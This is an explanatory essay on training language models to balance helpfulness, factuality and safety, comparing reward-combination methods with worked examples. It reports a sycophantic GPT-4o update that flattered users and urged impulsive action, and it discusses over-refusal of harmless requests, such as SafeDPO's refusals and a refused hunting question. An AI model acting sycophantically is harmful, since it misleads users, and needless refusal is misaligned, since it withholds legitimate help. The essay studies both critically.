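Conflicting labels cannot explain this failure. For joint training, Plaut averaged the two scores and kept only pairs whose averages differed by at least 2. The two differences must then add up to at least 4, and neither can exceed 3, so the preferred attempt dominated the other in every pair, scoring at least one point higher on each criterion. This rule also left far fewer pairs than in the other datasets, which Plaut names as a possible cause. Some of the best attempts came from much stronger models, including GPT-5.1, and the smaller models may have been unable to imitate them.

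Merged data can also work well. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-7B on a mixture of ordinary instructions and safety comparisons, using four preference-training methods, in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. On one set of harmful prompts unlike those in training, the starting model complied 91% of the time. DPO reduced this to 2.6% and RLHF to 0.4%. When the model sampled with little randomness, no method made it refuse more than 2.2% of harmless requests.

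These harmless requests were ordinary instructions, which are easier to recognise as harmless than Tanwar and Atanasova's alarming-sounding prompts. Janiak and colleagues also had to limit how far RLHF moved the model from its reference version, because false refusals rose steeply beyond a certain distance. No method was best on every criterion. For example, DPO did best on safety, but its responses were long.

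### User approval and factuality

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI said the cause was a change to the reward, which added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's admission that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

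The example about cold medicine shows how this can happen even if nobody lowers a weight on purpose. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for helpfulness, factuality and safety, response B beats A by 6.6 to 5.1. Suppose users, who cannot spot A's false claim, give A an approval score of 9 and B a score of 4. If approval makes up 30% of the new reward and the old reward 70%, A scores 6.27 and B scores 5.82. The share of factuality in the total has fallen from 0.5 to 0.35, and the response with the false claim now wins. (OpenAI has not published its actual weights.)

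OpenAI also relied on user approval when it decided to release the update. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy and the company's other evaluations missed it. Users who compared the new version with the old one rated it well, and the company went ahead, although a test based on user approval was unlikely to reveal the harm done by training on it.

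This loss was avoidable, since the previous version was less sycophantic and OpenAI could restore it. But the episode is only indirect evidence about factuality, because OpenAI described flattery and bad encouragement, not a measured drop in accuracy, and changed a commercial product without experimental controls. The UltraFeedback runs by Tsoi and Dönmez are closer to a test, and models trained partly on helpfulness labels ended up less truthful than the reference model, even after the researchers dealt with repetitive text.

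Factuality does not have to fall when it has its own labels. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues used ordinary DPO to train Llama 3 on data for helpfulness, safety and truthfulness in turn. Its score on TruthfulQA rose from 53.4% to 67.0%, and its helpfulness win rate from 50.0% to 70.9%. The share of harmless responses rose only from 46.7% to 52.7%, whereas safety training alone had raised it to 90.4%. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, likewise found that making a model more truthful can weaken its refusals of harmful requests.

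## How can one compromise be trained while the criteria stay separate?

A developer who keeps a separate label or score for each criterion must still combine them into one update to the model's parameters at every training step. Current methods do this by combining rewards, imposing a limit, combining gradients or selecting training pairs. According to the survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), keeping the criteria separate preserves trade-offs that a single score hides, but makes training slower and less stable.

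### Separate reward models and a weighted sum

The simplest method is to train one reward model per criterion, or one model with several outputs, and combine the outputs in a weighted sum, where the weights set the trade-off. RLHF then runs as usual, and the developer's main problem is choosing the weights. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights from the ratings.

They chose ten safety rules, such as one against stereotyping, and had a Llama 3 model rate the responses in about 70,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF on each rule. They then compared two properties of each rule. Its accuracy is how often it gives the higher rating to the response people preferred. Its entropy H measures how evenly its ratings spread over the scale, and is zero if every response gets the same rating. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.84 on HH-RLHF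 and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The method therefore sets

wₖ = exp(−Hₖ / τ) / (sum over all rules j of exp(−Hⱼ / τ)), with τ = 2.

A rule with an entropy of 0.5 gets 1.65 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 1.5. Weighting the rules this way gave 88.5% accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, where a reward model picks the better of two responses. Equal weights gave 85.5%, and a single Bradley-Terry reward model with the same starting parameters gave 82.7%. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

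Entropy is a questionable basis for weighting rules, though. A rule that gives every response the same rating gets the largest weight, even though its ratings don't distinguish between responses. A rule that spreads its ratings evenly over the scale could still order every pair correctly. The paper includes a theorem that if the weight of a "maximally entropic" rule starts at or near zero, it stays small during training. But the paper defines such a rule as one that does not rate correct responses above incorrect ones, which is a condition on accuracy, so the link to entropy depends on the correlation measured across ten rules.

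The weights also reflect how well each rule predicts labels, not how much it matters. The method is therefore better suited to combining several noisy measures of safety than to deciding between safety and helpfulness. The experiments cover only the reward model, so they don't show whether a policy trained on it would behave better.

### When different reward vectors give the same training signal

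Many recent models learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares a model's responses to the same prompt with one another. For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses and each gets a reward r. Training then raises or lowers the probability of a response according to its advantage:

advantage = (r − group mean of r) / (group standard deviation of r).

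When there are several rewards, developers usually add them up before this step. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that two reward vectors with the same weighted sum then produce the same advantage, however different the vectors are. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, points out that different sums can also produce the same advantages. With two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1, the advantages are 0.71 and −0.71 if one response earns both rewards and the other earns neither. The advantages don't change if the better response earns only one reward, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference between the sums.

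GDPO normalises each reward within the group, then adds the results. If one of two responses scores higher on both rewards, their advantages are 1.41 and −1.41, twice as large as when it scores higher on only one. Finally, GDPO rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

Here are the two methods applied to the four responses about cold medicine, with equal weights and without the last rescaling.

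| Response | Sum of scores | Advantage, adding first | Advantage, normalising first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| B | 18 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| C | 18 | 0.5 | −0.02 |
| D | 15 | −1.5 | −0.68 |

GDPO separates A, B and C by dividing each score by its standard deviation (2.5 for helpfulness, 2.6 for factuality and 3.2 for safety). Safety gets the smallest weight because it happened to vary most among these four responses. Without D, all three standard deviations are 3 and A, B and C tie again at zero, so a dominated response determines the order of the others, as it did when a Bradley-Terry model was fitted to pooled comparisons. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* objects more generally that normalising rewards separately still weights them implicitly, and that conflicting gradients can still interfere.

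GDPO can also fail to separate the cases it was designed for. When two equally weighted binary criteria conflict completely, it gives no training signal, and neither does adding the rewards first. Suppose three responses each earn exactly one of the two rewards, the first two earning one and the third the other. Adding first gives every response an advantage of zero. GDPO does the same, because the normalised rewards, (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), cancel exactly. Liu, Dong and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here, but that requires unequal weights.

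GDPO still did better in practice. In a test of tool use over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy and produced the required format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. A simpler fix is to drop the division by the standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek does this for its V3.2 model, but when they tested this variant, their own model never learned the required format.

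*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different fault, which is that a reward with a large scale can dominate the denominator. This happens because the variance of a sum of rewards is the sum of all their variances and covariances. In an example with three rewards, one accounts for 91% of the total. The method keeps the summed reward in the numerator and divides by the square root of the summed correlations, which do not depend on scale.

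A 7-billion-parameter model solved an average of 51.5% of problems across four coding benchmarks after training with CorrGRPO, compared with 48.9% with GDPO and 47.3% with GRPO. CorrGRPO also had the highest average at each of the three smaller model sizes. These results fit poorly with the explanation behind GDPO. In the example with two responses and two rewards, CorrGRPO gives advantages of 0.5 and −0.5 whether the better response leads on one reward or on both. GDPO removes this defect, yet CorrGRPO did better. Perhaps the size of the training steps matters more than the lost distinctions.

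We can't conclude much about helpfulness, factuality and safety from either comparison. Several of the coding rewards tend to rise together because a program must compile before it can run and run before it can pass its tests. But Hu and colleagues also report gains for agents that must be useful while resisting malicious instructions, where the rewards can conflict.

### Gates and products

With a gate, one criterion determines whether another counts. Meta trained Llama 2, released in 2023, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, each scoring responses from 0 to 1. The policy's reward was the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Meta rescaled the chosen score before using it in training. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta went back to a single reward model covering different capabilities.

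Switching between two scores in this way can violate dominance. With a threshold of 4 on the ten-point scale, a response with a safety score of 3 and a helpfulness score of 1 gets a reward of 3, because its safety score is below the threshold. A response with a safety score of 4 and a helpfulness score of 2 is better on both criteria but gets a reward of only 2. With Llama 2's low threshold, this can only happen to responses with helpfulness scores below 0.15, so it probably did little harm.

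Adding a gated reward to the other reward, instead of replacing one with the other, avoids the problem. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested a version in which a model solving mathematics problems gets one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens, but the second counts only if the answer is correct. They introduced the gate because adjusting the reward weights had failed. Brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics, so the model learned it first, at the expense of accuracy. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to AIME competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points.

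| DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME problems | Correct | Too long |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always counts | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length always counts | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Both methods made the model less accurate than before training when used without the gate, but GDPO with the gate made it more accurate and still removed most of the overlong answers. The effect of the weights also became more predictable, since lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of long answers. This kind of gate needs a reliable test for the priority criterion. Software can check a mathematical answer, but if a safety model wrongly rejected a harmless response, the gate would also cancel all of that response's reward for helpfulness.

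Multiplying the scores reduces the reward gradually as safety falls, rather than cutting it off at a threshold. In OpenAI's "safe-completion" training, described in 2025 and used for GPT-5, the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score. Earlier models had learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse, whereas this reward depends on the response. For the question about hiding a licence plate to steal petrol, full instructions earn no reward because their safety score is zero, and a bare refusal earns little because it hardly helps. A response that declines but explains where to find help with fuel costs can score higher than both. OpenAI reported that the method made responses more helpful and also safer, especially for requests with both harmless and harmful uses.

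Multiplying scores penalizes a response for a low score only if that criterion is included in the product. In the cold medicine example, helpfulness times safety is 54 for A, 27 for C, 18 for B and 10 for D, so A ranks first despite its false claim.

### Limits instead of weights

Many developers would find it easier to name an acceptable level of harm than a rate at which to exchange helpfulness for safety. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on expected harm. In terms of average scores, with t as the required safety level, the task is to

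maximise J_help(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to J_safe(π) ≥ t.

The standard tool for such problems is the Lagrangian, which replaces the limit with a price λ ≥ 0 for each point by which safety falls short:

L(π, λ) = J_help(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + λ · (J_safe(π) − t).

For a given λ, the term −λt is a constant and does not affect which policy is best. The remaining terms are the average of helpfulness + λ · safety, minus the KL penalty. That is ordinary RLHF with a scalar reward, so the solution has the usual form:

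π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp((helpfulness(y) + λ · safety(y)) / β) / Z(x).

Dividing the reward by 1 + λ turns it into a weighted sum with trade-off weights 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ). The developer chooses t, the minimum average safety, and training finds λ. Training improves the policy for the current λ, then measures its average safety. It raises λ if safety is below t and lowers it, but never below zero, if safety is above t. Because the attainable averages form a convex set, some λ gives the best policy that meets the minimum, provided at least one policy has average safety above t.

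Training with a limit therefore still uses a weighted sum. The limit changes how the weight is set, and the weight adjusts if the model or the prompts change.

The limit in Safe RLHF applies to an average over prompts and responses. Very safe answers about bread can therefore make up for a few dangerous ones about explosives. If every response about cold medicine must instead have a safety score of at least 6, only A and C are left, and A is more helpful. If every response must also have a factuality score of at least 5, only C is left, with a helpfulness score of 3.

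If the same two limits apply to the averages and we ignore the KL penalty, the most helpful policy gives A to five users in nine, B to two and C to two. Average factuality is exactly 5, average safety is exactly 6, and average helpfulness is 7, compared with 3 for C. But seven users in nine get a response that breaks one of the limits, either A, which makes a false claim, or B, which omits the warning about drowsiness.

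In this example, factuality and safety each get a weight of 1, equal to the weight on helpfulness. A, B and C then all score 18, so maximizing the reward alone does not single out the five-two-two mixture. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each response the same probability, the KL penalty makes the solution unique, at weights of about 0.98 and 0.99. The result is very sensitive to these weights. If both are 0.95, the policy gives A 79% of the time, and if both are 1.05, it gives C 79% of the time.

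This sensitivity helps explain why, according to Agnihotri's thesis, Lagrangian methods often satisfy limits poorly or oscillate. When λ is too low, the policy is too risky, so training raises λ. The policy then becomes more cautious, λ falls and the cycle can repeat. The thesis proposes MOPO, which maximises one criterion while holding the others above adjustable thresholds. Its updates have a closed form, and Agnihotri reports that it scales to models with several billion parameters and is robust to changes in its settings.

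*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to a limit on each response. It defines a reward equal to helpfulness for safe responses and minus infinity for unsafe ones. In the usual solution, exp(−∞) is zero, so the best policy never produces an unsafe response and ranks the safe ones by helpfulness. This is again one score per response, provided minus infinity is allowed as a score. A large finite penalty has nearly the same effect. Suppose helpfulness runs from 0 to 10, β is 0.1 and at least 1% of the reference model's responses to each prompt are safe. By the paper's bound, a penalty of about 12 then keeps the best policy's chance of an unsafe response below one in a million.

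SafeDPO reaches this objective without a reward model. It needs pairs with a helpfulness label and a record of whether each response is safe, and it edits them before running DPO:

- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, the labels are swapped.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

An optional margin in the loss widens the gap between safe and unsafe responses. In theory it leaves the best policy unchanged, though a very large margin reduced helpfulness in practice.

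Kim, Kim and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them on XSTest. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless prompts that sound unsafe, such as a question about killing someone in a video game.

| Training | Safe responses to unsafe prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO on safety | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| DPO without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
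| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Dropping bad pairs had much less effect than swapping them, probably because it left few training examples of an unsafe response losing. SafeDPO had a perfect safety score but about four times as many needless refusals as Safe RLHF. Kim, Kim and colleagues attribute this to the strict limit, which encourages caution in doubtful cases. That is plausible, but the table doesn't show whether the kind of limit or the strength of the safety training was responsible, and DPO on safety alone, which has no limit, came out close to Safe RLHF.

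In a human evaluation on 100 questions from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, the difference in results between the two limits nearly disappeared. SafeDPO scored 0.94 for safety and 0.50 for helpfulness, and Safe RLHF scored 0.93 and 0.50. Before preference training, the model scored 0.43 for safety and 0.87 for helpfulness.

### Combining the gradients

For each criterion, training computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would alter that criterion's loss fastest. Because a weighted sum of the gradients can miss a step that would improve every criterion, *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* presents RACO, which corrects each step before taking it:

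1. Compute the DPO loss and its gradient for each criterion.
2. Add the gradients with the developer's trade-off weights to get the basic step.
3. Among all steps within a certain distance of the basic one, find the step that does most for the criterion that gains least. The distance is c times the length of the basic step. The correction that leads there is itself a mixture of the gradients.
4. Cap each gradient's share of that mixture at the criterion's trade-off weight, so that a criterion with a small weight cannot take over the correction.
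5. Rescale the capped mixture to the permitted length, add it to the basic step and update the model.

The correction reduces damage but does not always prevent it. Suppose two criteria have gradients of length 1 that point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.8), and weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The basic step improves the first criterion at a rate of 0.64 and worsens the second at a rate of 0.44. With c = 0.4, the setting used for several of the models, the corrected step improves the first at a rate of 0.43 and still worsens the second at a rate of 0.18. The cap has no effect here because the correction consists entirely of the second gradient, and rescaling produces the same correction from a fifth of that gradient as from all of it.

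The paper proves that any point RACO converges to is Pareto-critical, meaning that no small change lowers every loss at once. It is also a critical point of the weighted sum of the losses. Ordinary DPO loss weighting targets the same kind of point, so any advantage RACO has must come from the path training takes, where it stops, and which of several such points it finds.

The training method seems to matter. In one experiment, researchers trained models on 92,858 pairs of summaries. People labeled which summary in each pair was better in quality, and the shorter one always counted as more concise. The two labels conflicted on 60% of pairs. When the criteria had unequal weights, RACO improved both, while the other methods generally improved the more heavily weighted one at the expense of the other.

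The results for helpfulness and harmlessness were less uniform. GPT-5.1, instructed to put harmlessness first, compared responses from RACO with those from two other methods. RACO won between 53% and 77% of comparisons when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8. At lower weights, several of its win rates fell below 50%, one to 43%. The researchers explain that in those cases the rival models were slightly more harmless but much less helpful, and that a judge with those instructions would overlook the difference in helpfulness.

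### Changing the training pairs

Developers can replace the conflicting pairs that damage training. Li, Zhang and colleagues, who measured this damage, also proposed a method called SIPO. For a conflicting pair, it looks for a third response that is better than both on every criterion.

SIPO first trains one DPO model per criterion. It samples new responses by mixing these models' token predictions under several sets of weights. The mixed model then reviews each response against each criterion and rewrites it. SIPO keeps a rewritten response only if the DPO models' implicit rewards rank it above both responses in the original pair, on every criterion and on several mixtures of criteria. If more than one passes, SIPO keeps the one with the highest average reward. Each DPO model then trains further on two new pairs, in which the new response is preferred to each of the original two.

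For the conflict between A and B, such a response would score above 9 for helpfulness and factuality and above 6 for safety. It could be A's full plan with the false claim corrected and a clearer warning about drowsiness. This is possible with cold medicine, but no such response exists if the pair is full instructions for stealing petrol and a refusal.

On the dataset of mostly harmful questions, SIPO raised the helpfulness reward by an average of 2.1 and the harmlessness reward by 3.0 compared with the other methods. However, separate reward models rated the new responses much more harmless than either original but 0.4 lower on helpfulness than the more helpful one, so they had not beaten both. The filter had relied on the implicit rewards of the models being trained, which evidently overrated some responses. On pairs without a conflict, SIPO did not help, and sometimes it did worse than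 mixing the models' predictions. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested only one round of SIPO, with two criteria per dataset.

In *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026) select what they call reward-consistent pairs, in which one response dominates the other. They started with a model trained for harmlessness, which gave harmless responses 90.4% of the time and had a helpfulness win rate of 35.9%. Further training on a helpfulness dataset raised the win rate to 72.3% but cut harmlessness to 56.5%. Training on only the consistent pairs in that dataset kept harmlessness at 91.0% but raised the win rate to just 43.4%, perhaps because filtering left less data.

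The method therefore generates new pairs instead of only discarding old ones. For each prompt, the model writes eight responses to add to the original two. Reward models score all ten on every criterion, and the method keeps the consistent pair with the largest gap in weighted reward. The table shows the results of training on harmlessness and helpfulness together.

| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
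|---|---|---|
| DPO, original pairs | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| DPO, new pairs with the highest and lowest average reward | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| DPO, new consistent pairs | 96.3% | 77.0% |

The third row is the most informative comparison because it also uses newly sampled responses but ignores whether the criteria agree. Most of the improvement in harmlessness comes from new responses and better scoring. Requiring the criteria to agree adds 2 points of harmlessness and 7 of helpfulness. When truthfulness was added as a third criterion, training on the consistent pairs gave the best result on all three. The TruthfulQA score was 68.9%, compared with 66.2% for the pairs chosen by average reward and 57.0% for the original pairs.

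Selecting for agreement leaves part of the compromise undecided. In the cold medicine example, B over D is the only consistent pair of the six, so no label compares A, B and C with one another. Their order depends on the reference model and on side effects of training. The trade-off weights don't settle the order, because they only choose between consistent pairs and here there is one. Xu, Tong and colleagues found that putting back a small share of inconsistent pairs, about 5–10%, made the model more helpful and only slightly less harmless. With more than 20%, harmlessness could fall below that of the competing methods.

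## Can one model offer many trade-offs?

The training methods described so far each produce one model with one trade-off between helpfulness, factuality and safety. People who want a different balance need a model trained with different weights, and there are infinitely many possible weights. A developer can train several models with different weights and let someone choose among them later, or try to get many trade-offs from fewer training runs.

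### One model for each set of weights

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, introduced MODPO, the method that Tsoi and Dönmez used to test which criteria can improve together. It starts from the best policy for the weighted reward w · r₁ + (1 − w) · r₂, where r₁ is the reward for helpfulness and r₂ the reward for a second criterion. As before, let z be the difference between the two implicit rewards in DPO. For this policy,

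z = w · (r₁(y₁) − r₁(y₂)) + (1 − w) · m, where m = r₂(y₁) − r₂(y₂).

Solving for the difference in helpfulness and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry loss for helpfulness labels gives the MODPO loss:

−log σ( (z − (1 − w) · m) / w ).

The margin m comes from a separate reward model for the second criterion. When w = 1, the margin drops out and the loss is ordinary DPO.

Suppose a helpfulness label favours response A over B, but a factuality reward model scores A 2 points lower. With w = 0.5 and m = −2, the loss is −log σ(2z + 2). At the start of training, z is 0 and the slope of the loss is −0.24, compared with −0.5 for DPO, so the label pushes the model towards A less than half as hard. If the factuality model had scored A 2 points higher, the slope would have been −1.76.

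With many labels, the second criterion can reverse the result. If 73% of helpfulness judges prefer A, the difference in helpfulness is 1, and the average loss is lowest when 2z + 2 = 1. That gives z = −0.5, so the policy favours B. The weighted sum gives the same value, 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−2) = −0.5. DPO loss weighting, with equal weights and one label per criterion, would leave A and B tied because it does not use the size of the factuality difference.

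A developer can train the factuality reward model once and reuse it for every set of weights w, so each additional model takes about as much computation as a DPO run. Zhou and colleagues report that MODPO matches or beats RLHF with weighted rewards while using about a third of the computation. But each new set of weights needs its own training run.

### Merging trained models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, developed the approach behind DPO soups, which needs only one model per criterion, all trained from the same starting parameters. For two criteria, the merged parameters are

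θ = w · θ₁ + (1 − w) · θ₂.

Changing w takes no further training. The developer can try several values on a set of examples and keep the best.

The RLHF solution suggests why averaging parameters might work. The best policies for r₁ and r₂ are proportional to π₀ · exp(r₁/β) and π₀ · exp(r₂/β). Averaging their logarithms with weights w and 1 − w gives a policy proportional to π₀ · exp((w · r₁ + (1 − w) · r₂)/β), which is the best policy for the weighted reward. Averaging parameters gives nearly the same result as averaging log-probabilities when the changes to the network are small.

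Rame and colleagues rely on two working hypotheses. The first is that the merged model scores at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the separate models' scores, which a company could achieve by randomly assigning users to the models in the same proportions. The second is that the merged models cover the Pareto front. They prove that both hypotheses hold approximately in a simplified case where the rewards are quadratic and the models stay close together. The first hypothesis fails for networks trained from scratch.

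In their experiments, merging did about as well as direct training. They trained LLaMA-7B to write summaries, with one reward for completeness and another for factuality, and measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point (smaller is better). On news articles, merging scored 0.367 and direct training 0.340. On Reddit posts, merging scored 1.176 and direct training 1.186.

Tsoi and Dönmez tested model merging for helpfulness and harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained MODPO models at six weights from 0 to 1, then tried to match models trained directly at weights in between. One method used the trained model with the nearest weight, and another merged the two nearest models equally. The table shows the average distance from the directly trained models at four target weights.

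| Method | Gap in helpfulness reward | Gap in harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest of six models | 1.06 | 2.32 |
| Nearest of three models | 2.01 | 2.79 |
| Merging two neighbours out of six | 1.11 | 1.18 |

Merging came closest to direct training overall, but at a weight of 0.9 its helpfulness was far from that of the directly trained model. The gaps count differences in either direction, so they measure how closely a method matches direct training, not how good the resulting model is. Tsoi and Dönmez also trained only one model per weight, so some of each gap may be ordinary variation between training runs.

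### Writing the weights into the prompt

A single model can offer many trade-offs if it receives the weights as input. Lee and colleagues do this with MAESTRO, which puts a sentence such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before the user's request. During training, the software draws a set of weights, writes them into the prompt and rewards the response with the corresponding weighted sum, so the model learns to adjust its responses to the stated percentages.

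The developer has to decide which weights to train on, and often draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random weights that sum to one. Its parameters, α, determine whether most draws are balanced or extreme. Lee and colleagues found that mostly balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but badly for humour and helpfulness, where extreme weights did better.

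MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution during training. Its objective is to

maximise over policies the minimum over α of the average weighted reward, with weights drawn from Dirichlet(α).

In each round, the model responds to eight prompts, and the software shifts α towards the weights that earned the lowest rewards. The model then trains on 64 prompts with weights drawn from the new distribution. Limits on α stop the distribution from collapsing onto the worst set of weights, which could change from round to round.

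A low reward does not always mean that the model has more to learn. In the earlier example with responses scoring (10, 0) and (0, 10), the best possible weighted reward is 10 when all the weight is on one objective and 5 when the weights are equal. Even a perfect model would therefore earn the least with equal weights, and MAESTRO would keep training it there. In practice, MAESTRO still matched or beat all three fixed distributions that the researchers tried, although the gain for harmlessness and helpfulness was modest.

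Training MAESTRO took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 18.53 for merging and 101.94 for RLHF with a separate run at each of eleven weights. That is about as long as one of those RLHF runs. MAESTRO had the best Pareto front on most tasks, and on harmlessness and helpfulness it stayed ahead when reward models not used in training rescored the responses.

Changing the percentages changes how the model answers the same question. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model with all the weight on helpfulness listed deer, ducks and other game. The model with equal weights also gave advice about licences and local laws, and the model with all the weight on harmlessness refused to answer. The equal-weight answer is arguably the best of the three for any user, since hunting is legal in many places and the refusal protects nobody.

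A model's responses may also depend only loosely on the weights it is given. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* found that with MO-ODPO, an earlier method that also puts the weights in the prompt, responses generated under different weights often earned similar rewards. The paper adds a second loss, which lowers the probability of a response under weights other than the ones that produced it. On PKU-SafeRLHF, this cut the spread of rewards under the same weights from 0.62 to 0.29 and raised the hypervolume, a measure of how much the front covers, from 1.54 to 2.70. Some overlap is still desirable, because the model should prefer a response that dominates the others, as B dominates D, whatever the weights are.

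### λ-DPO and its claims

Sun and colleagues claim similar flexibility for λ-DPO, in which λ stands for the trade-off weights. The method trains on all the candidate responses to a prompt at once. It converts the policy's probabilities into a share for each of the N candidates:

P(yᵢ) = (π(yᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ))^β / (sum over all candidates j of (π(yⱼ) / π₀(yⱼ))^β).

Each criterion k has a target distribution pₖ over the same candidates. The method mixes these targets and trains the policy to match the mixture:

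p_λ(yᵢ) = sum over k of λₖ · pₖ(yᵢ), with loss −(sum over i of p_λ(yᵢ) · log P(yᵢ)).

The loss is lowest when P equals p_λ. Suppose each criterion's target for the cold medicine responses is proportional to its scores. A's share is then 9/23 for helpfulness, 3/26 for factuality and 6/20 for safety. With equal weights, the mixed target is 27% for A, 25% for B, 27% for C and 21% for D. This target includes all four responses and, unlike a single DPO label, limits how large any response's lead can grow. With β = 0.1 and equal probabilities in the reference model, the trained policy produces A about 13 times as often as D.

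The paper argues that a single score cannot in general express how several criteria each rank responses. But for any given λ, its own method also learns a single score per response, because the implicit reward at the optimum is log p_λ plus a constant.

Sun and colleagues write that a user can change λ after training to get a different trade-off from the same model. The equations do not support this. The policy π(y | x) receives the prompt but not λ, so there is nothing for the user to change. Nor does drawing random values of λ during training teach the model several trade-offs. The appendix gives the loss as

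L(λ) = sum over k of λₖ · Lₖ,

where Lₖ is the loss for criterion k alone. This is linear in λ. If λ is uniform over all possible weights for m criteria, each λₖ averages 1/m, and the expected loss is exactly the loss for the equal-weight mixture. Random weights only add noise to the training steps. In the experiments that compare values of λ, each value has its own trained model. Writing λ into the prompt, as MAESTRO does with its weights, would remove this problem because P would then depend on λ.

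The method did improve benchmark scores. Sun and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback and compared λ-DPO with DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Model | SimPO | DPO | λ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.7% | 43.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 1.8B | 36.8% | 36.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.2% | 58.4% | 63.3% |
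| Qwen2 7B | 60.3% | 60.5% | 61.5% |

Most of the gain seems to come from training on whole lists of responses rather than from mixing criteria. Sun and colleagues also trained Llama 3.2 1B with λ-DPO on one criterion at a time. The four resulting models scored between 45.5% and 45.8%, about 2 points above DPO. Mixing the criteria equally added only about half a point more.

Even that half point depends on one small benchmark, WSC273, which has 273 questions about what a pronoun refers to. The mixture answered 11 to 13 more of these questions correctly than the single-criterion models. On the other five benchmarks, its average is 40.5%, slightly below the averages of all four single-criterion models.

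The paper also describes a scheduler that fits a quadratic function to the average benchmark scores of the five models above, then draws λ more often from values where the function predicts a high score. The function has 15 coefficients, so five scores cannot determine it. Because the loss is linear, the scheduler is equivalent to a fixed mixture. For the ten values of λ listed in the appendix, the equivalent weights are about 0.20, 0.23, 0.32 and 0.25. The scheduler raised the average from 46.2% to 46.8%, but it had been fitted to scores on the same benchmarks used to measure the improvement.

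None of the six benchmarks measures safety, and UltraFeedback has no safety ratings. Apart from TruthfulQA, the benchmarks test knowledge, common sense, language and mathematics. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not fully reflect safety-critical behaviour. The results support using listwise training to raise benchmark scores, but they don't show that λ-DPO can balance helpfulness, factuality and safety.

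### A small portfolio of models

A company may not need a continuous range of trade-offs, because a model trained for one set of weights is often nearly the best for others too. Kim, Moondra and colleagues therefore choose a portfolio, a small set of models in which at least one is nearly the best for any set of weights.

Write J_w(π) for a policy's average weighted reward minus its penalty for moving away from the reference model, and opt_w for the highest value that any policy reaches with weights w. A portfolio is (ε, δ)-approximate if, for every w, at least one of its policies satisfies

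J_w(π) ≥ (1 − ε) · opt_w − δ.

The PALM algorithm first lays out a grid of weights. It trains a model for one point on the grid, checks which other points that model already serves well enough, and trains another only where necessary. Finally, it removes models that the others make redundant.

PALM can often show that an existing model is good enough without training a new one for comparison. For example, assume the best possible reward without the penalty is 8 when helpfulness has a weight of 0.2 and 6 when it has a weight of 0.8. Each policy's weighted reward is linear in the weights, so the best possible reward at 0.5 is at most the average of the two, 7. If the first model averages 5 for helpfulness and 8.75 for safety, it scores 6.875 at equal weights, which is within 2% of the best possible reward.

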